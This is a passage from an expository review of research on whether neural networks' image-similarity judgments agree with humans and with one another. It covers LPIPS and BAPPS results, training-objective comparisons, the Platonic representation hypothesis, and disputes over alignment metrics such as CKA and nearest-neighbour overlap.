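The differences are small. Scores across the study ranged from 65.0 to 69.7, so even the worst network beat the 63.8 scored by FSIM, the best hand-designed formula of 2018. EfficientNet-B5, the more accurate network, beats L2 by 4.0 points, about a third less than ResNet-6's margin of 5.9.

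The transformers too scored well above the hand-designed formulas, so the basic finding does not depend on convolution.

With a slightly different distance, a ResNet-6 stopped early in training scored 70.2. This matches the best score in the 2018 study, which came from an AlexNet trained directly on BAPPS judgments. But Kumar and colleagues chose the ResNet-6 by comparing many networks on BAPPS, so human judgments influenced the choice.

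### Explanations that Kumar and colleagues tested

Why would a better classifier agree less with people? Kumar and colleagues tried several explanations:

- **The distance formula is too strict.** The usual recipe compares the two patches position by position, which may penalise shifted images. Averaging each layer's activations over the whole patch first raised ResNet-6 from 69.1 to 69.7, but more accurate networks still scored lower.
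- **Better classifiers ignore distortions.** A blurred dog is still a dog, so a good classifier might stop registering blur. The team took triplets on which all judges agreed and measured how much farther away the network placed the rejected patch. This margin did not predict the BAPPS score, and in ResNet-200 it stayed fairly constant during training while the score fell.
- **The useful features are in particular layers.** The third of four stages gave the best score at every depth, but deeper networks did worse even there.
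- **ImageNet's categories are too fine.** Training on between 50 and 900 of the 1,000 categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 without closing it.
- **Shortcuts spoil the features.** ResNets without shortcuts showed the same pattern.
- **Better classifiers depend too much on fine detail.** In fact ResNet-6 depended on it more than ResNet-200 did.

None of these explained the decline, and the team did not identify a cause. When they fitted channel weights to human judgments, as in calibrated LPIPS, the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. The larger network's features therefore seem to retain much of what people respond to, but weighting every channel equally gives them the wrong emphasis.

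These results count against the slogan "a good feature is a good feature", at least if "good" means good for classifying objects. They also fit poorly with the later prediction that more capable models align more closely, although that prediction is about agreement between networks.

### Changing only the training objective

All of Kumar's networks learned to classify, so they can't show whether the training task itself matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* comes close to isolating the task by comparing 11 networks that share one design and one set of training images but differ in how far training rewards naming the object or modelling the images themselves.

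The method relies on using a classifier's output in two ways. For an image $x$, the network produces a score $f_k(x)$ for each category $k$. The relative sizes of the scores give the probability of each label, and their overall size can serve as a measure of how probable the image is:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},\qquad p(x)\propto\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Training on the left-hand quantity gives an ordinary classifier. Training on the right-hand quantity raises the total for real images and lowers it for artificial images to which the network currently assigns high probability. A mixing number balances the two objectives and varies in steps of 0.1 from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure image modelling).

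The best 2AFC score on BAPPS came at a mixture of 0.6. On the test of just noticeable differences, the same network scored 57.5%, slightly below the 58.4% of the best ordinary classifier tested. The team ran five other comparisons with people, including how glossy a surface looks and which parts of a picture identify an object. The best mixture varied between 0.3 and 0.8 and was never at either end of the scale.

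The mixture's benefit on BAPPS is hard to estimate because the paper shows the 2AFC scores only in a graph, and they come from two training runs per mixture. The scores of Kumar's 722 networks differed by less than five points, so the effect is probably no more than a few points.

The control is also incomplete because, to save computing power, the team ran the ImageNet networks on the compressed codes of a single pretrained autoencoder instead of on pixels. All 11 networks therefore depended on the information the autoencoder kept, which may have made their distances more alike. The autoencoder's own features did worse than the mixtures, so it does not account for the whole result.

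### Levels and senses of similarity

BAPPS tests only low-level distortions of small patches, so the decline that Kumar and colleagues found may not extend to similarity in general. A network's similarity scores could match human judgments less closely for blur and noise but more closely for what a picture shows.

By 2023, researchers were studying higher-level similarity directly. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used judgments in which people pick the odd one out of three photographs of everyday objects. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, they found that the training objective and the training images mattered more than the architecture. That year, Stephanie Fu and colleagues, including Zhang and Isola, introduced DreamSim, a metric fitted to human judgments of artificial images. The images in their dataset, NIGHTS, vary the way an image generator's outputs do, rather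 than by added blur or noise.

*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* compares metrics on both datasets. The table shows the percentage of the time that some of these metrics matched people's choices. PSNR is a rescaled form of mean squared error. CLIP and DINOv3 are large general-purpose vision models. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv3 was trained without labels. The last metric is the team's own, which they fitted to human judgments.

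| Metric | BAPPS | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| SSIM | 64.1 | 62.1 |
| CLIP | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| DINOv3 | 64.0 | 85.1 |
| LPIPS | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 95.7 |
| Observer model | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On BAPPS, CLIP does worse than pixel error, and DINOv3 does about as well as SSIM. On NIGHTS, both models beat LPIPS by about ten points. Whether more capable vision models agree better with human judgments therefore depends on the kind of similarity being judged. The BAPPS comparison may be unfair to CLIP and DINOv3 if it uses only their final outputs, since earlier layers tend to keep more fine detail.

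The table also shows that BAPPS is still unsolved in 2026. The best score in the comparison is 68.8, while two random judges agree 73.1% of the time and a metric that always matched the majority would score 79.7. These figures are averages over all triplets, so they are not directly comparable with the overall scores from 2018, which are averages over six test sets.

Results from the observer model may help explain why the two levels separate. The model uses features from a network whose four stages correspond to successive areas of the primate visual system, ending with the inferior temporal cortex. For low-level judgments, features from the middle stages improved predictions slightly, and features from the last stage made them worse. For NIGHTS, the last stage was far more useful than the first. The model reached its best predictions of low-level judgments with no more than about 10 dimensions,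 but needed roughly ten times as many for NIGHTS.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked 377 people to locate or describe features from six vision transformers. People understood features better in models whose representations matched human similarity judgments at the level of broad categories. Neither fine-grained agreement with people nor performance on other tasks predicted how well people understood the features, though six models are few for such comparisons.

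Even at a single level, people can judge similarity in several ways. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* reports about a million judgments in which people chose the odd one out of three images based on a stated aspect, such as colour, pose or lighting. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. LPIPS matched people's choices only 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, because each gives the same distances whatever the aspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that can take the aspect into account, reached 58.4%. A single fixed set of distances can't match all of these judgments, because the odd one out of the same three images can change with the aspect.

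## From agreement with people to agreement between networks

The experiments so far compare networks with people, but the Platonic representation hypothesis is mainly about how networks compare with one another. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are coming to represent the world in the same way, and that they increasingly share a statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the things outside.

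### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause is the growing number of tasks that networks learn. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because each task adds constraints. A network that only has to tell day from night could rely on overall brightness or the colour of the sky, but neither would be enough if it also had to name objects and judge their distance. More training data should have a similar effect, since each example also adds a constraint.

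The second is capacity. If a task has a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express something close to it, while two small networks may learn different approximations.

The third is a bias towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways. This tendency grows with size, they argue, so large networks should end up with similar solutions, even though very different internal computations could give the same answers.

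More data does not always make distances converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers networks whose output is a linear function of their features. Stretching the features and adjusting the output weights to compensate leaves every output the same but changes the distances between inputs, so the task alone can't determine those distances.

They tested this on simple linear networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of networks at each sample size passed the tests for matching neighbours or distances, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. But when they trained more realistic networks on 250,000 images without weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours, contrary to their prediction.

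### From shared statistics to shared distances

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each event produces one distinct image and one distinct sentence. A network learns by contrast: it receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best possible network of this kind has the inner products

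$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within a short time of each other, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and about 1.4 if they do so four times as often.

Because images and sentences correspond one to one with events, these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained only on images and one trained only on sentences therefore learn the same inner products, apart from the constant.

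Colour is a small real example. The team counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and measured the distances between 20 colour words in language models trained on text. The two sources led to similar distances between colours, which also roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect the differences people see. The evidence is limited, because the team presents the match in plots and the test covers only a few colours.

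Most images and sentences do not correspond one to one. It is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. In line with this, language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

The claim about reality also faces a philosophical objection, though one that doesn't affect the measurements of similarity. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right.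 Finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle it either. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment is compatible with a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

### How the hypothesis uses the 2018 study

Huh and colleagues cite the LPIPS study in a single sentence of their section on alignment with brains, as evidence that people and models agree about visual similarity even when the models were trained on seemingly unrelated tasks. Their section on agreement between models relies on other evidence, including the stitching experiments of Lenc and Vedaldi.

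Both papers compare representations by which inputs they place close together, and both attribute agreement to competence. The 2024 paper turns the idea that "a good feature is a good feature" into a prediction that alignment will grow as models become larger and more capable. It also extends the idea to language models and adds the claim about reality.

Agreement with people did not rise with network size in the 2018 results, and in Kumar and colleagues' tests it fell among the more accurate classifiers. The BAPPS judgments also concern distorted copies of a single patch, while the 2024 measurements concern how similar different photographs are. Two networks could agree about blur and noise but disagree about whether a street looks more like a bridge or a square.

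### What agreement with people implies

Suppose two networks each choose the patch that most people chose on 75% of triplets. How often do they agree with each other?

There are only two patches to choose from, so when both networks depart from the majority they must choose the same patch. If they depart from it on exactly the same triplets, they agree with each other 100% of the time. If they never do so on the same triplet, they agree only on the 50% where both match the majority, which is no better than two people tossing coins. If their errors are independent, they agree on

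$$0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$$

or 62.5% of triplets.

Closer agreement with people would narrow the range of possible agreement between networks. Two networks that each matched the majority on 90% of triplets would have to agree with each other on at least 80%. At the moderate levels found on BAPPS, agreement with people only loosely constrains agreement between networks. The 2AFC scores are averages over individual judges, so this calculation can't use them directly.

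Zhang and colleagues compared each network with people but did not report how often two networks chose the same patch. Such a figure would need careful interpretation because some triplets are easier than others. For example, two networks might each match the majority on 95% of easy triplets and 55% of hard ones, which averages to 75% if there are equal numbers of each. Even if their errors were independent within each group, the networks would agree on 90.5% of the easy triplets and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. If every triplet were equally hard, independent errors would produce only 62.5% agreement. The difference comes from the mix of easy and hard triplets, and can arise without any deeper reason for the networks to make the same errors.

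The 2018 result provides even less evidence that networks share individual features, which the universality hypothesis requires. Rotating the features leaves every distance the same, so the uncalibrated distance can't distinguish a network with a separate curve detector from one that spreads the same information over many units.

### Measuring agreement directly

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models with mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. For each input, they list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each of two representations and count how many appear in both lists. The score is the average share in common:

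$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$ are the two lists for input $i$. With $k=3$, one network might place a photograph of a cat nearest to a dog, a fox and a lion, and another might place it nearest to a lion, a dog and a cushion. The lists share two of three neighbours, so the score for this photograph is 0.67. If they shared one for a second photograph, the average would be 0.5. Neither the order within each list nor the distances affect the score.

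The team first measured alignment among 78 vision models by comparing each image's 10 nearest neighbours in a set of 1,000 photographs of scenes. They grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks were more closely aligned with others in their group.

The mix of models makes this result harder to interpret. Sixty of the 78 models were ResNets trained by contrastive learning, and 49 of those shared an 18-layer design but had different training images, some of them synthetic. Weak models may therefore have differed partly because their training images were of very different kinds. Only one network was untrained, so the comparison can't show how similar two untrained networks would be.

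To compare vision and language models, the team gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest alignment score. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

Chance alone would give a much lower score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if the two lists are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of appearing in the other. For $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}024$ pairs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Choosing the best pair of layers raises the chance level slightly. A score of 0.16 means that the models share on average 1.6 of 10 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and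 colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models.

The score also depends on how many inputs the test includes. Shi and colleagues kept $k$ at 10 and increased the number of captioned images from 256 to 16,384. The median vision-language score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the median rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. With more images, the ten nearest neighbors of each image are closer to it and harder to tell apart, so the test depends on finer distinctions. Scores from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

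### The dispute over model size

Larger models can appear more alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger and colleagues identified two such effects, one from width (the number of features in a layer) and one from depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two complete tables of inner products and gives 1 for a perfect match. With a fixed number of inputs, even unrelated representations get higher CKA scores as they become wider. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so the highest score among them is more likely to be high by chance.

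To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the highest score many times. They then took a threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of the shuffled scores did not exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour alignment and capability stayed near 0.85. A further test found no agreement on the distances between nearby inputs. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that their overall geometry is converging. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

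Shi and colleagues replied that the correction can remove a trend. The shuffled threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the real score. For example, if CKA rises from 0.40 in a small model to 0.45 in a larger one while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

They measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, using the highest score over all pairs of layers:

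| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The evidence for it is limited, partly because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each.

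Their results also raise doubts about the trend in shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large feature values before comparing models. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between nearest-neighbour alignment and model size was 0.84 with capping and −0.92 without it. CKA reversed in the same way. At least for this family and layer, whether larger models look more alike depends on the capping, which is done before any correction for size.

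### Shared order and shared distances

Nearest-neighbour alignment looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all inputs and depends on the size of their similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. For a global measure that ignores exact distances, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counts how many links two models have in common.

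After correction for size, both shared neighbours and shared tree links generally increased with model capacity. Both scores fell when the team also required the lengths of the shared links to match. At one setting, where a 10% difference in length reduced a link's contribution to about 39% of its full value, the average scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. The increase with capacity also became weaker as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues concluded that models agree on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, much more than on how far apart they are.

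The global part of this conclusion is less secure because the minimum spanning tree largely repeats the local test. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a possible reason why networks share neighbours but not distances in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They model a representation as a sum of directions for attributes, such as "furry" or "four-legged". An input has the same attributes in every network, but each network weights them differently. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore close together in every good network, though their exact distances vary. They also argue that wider networks have more room to keep different attributes apart, which would make some of the extra similarity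 between wide models genuine.

The 2AFC test in the 2018 study also measures only which of two images is closer to a reference, so even a perfect score would not show that a network's distances match human ones in size. The study's test of just noticeable differences goes somewhat further by ranking pairs with different references on a single scale, but it too depends only on order. The 2018 result is therefore better evidence for the claim about shared neighbours than for the claim about shared geometry.

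### Untrained networks can also agree

A trend with capability is less convincing because trained networks can be less alike than untrained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found this in 14 language models that processed 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

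All the models were transformers, so their common design probably accounts for much of the similarity before training, as it does for the random image networks in Amir and Weiss's theorem. High agreement between networks is therefore not enough to show that they have learned the same thing.

The trained models didn't consistently agree more on problems they could solve, either. They were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics showed the reverse, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows fewer correct methods, so successful models have less room to differ. This resembles the first cause proposed by Huh and colleagues, in which tighter constraints leave fewer possible representations.

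These results don't rule out convergence with scale. Training could first make networks less alike and then make the more capable ones more alike. Untrained networks may also agree for trivial reasons, such as grouping problems by length. For image networks, a fair test would compare agreement between trained networks with agreement between untrained networks of the same designs, using the same photographs.
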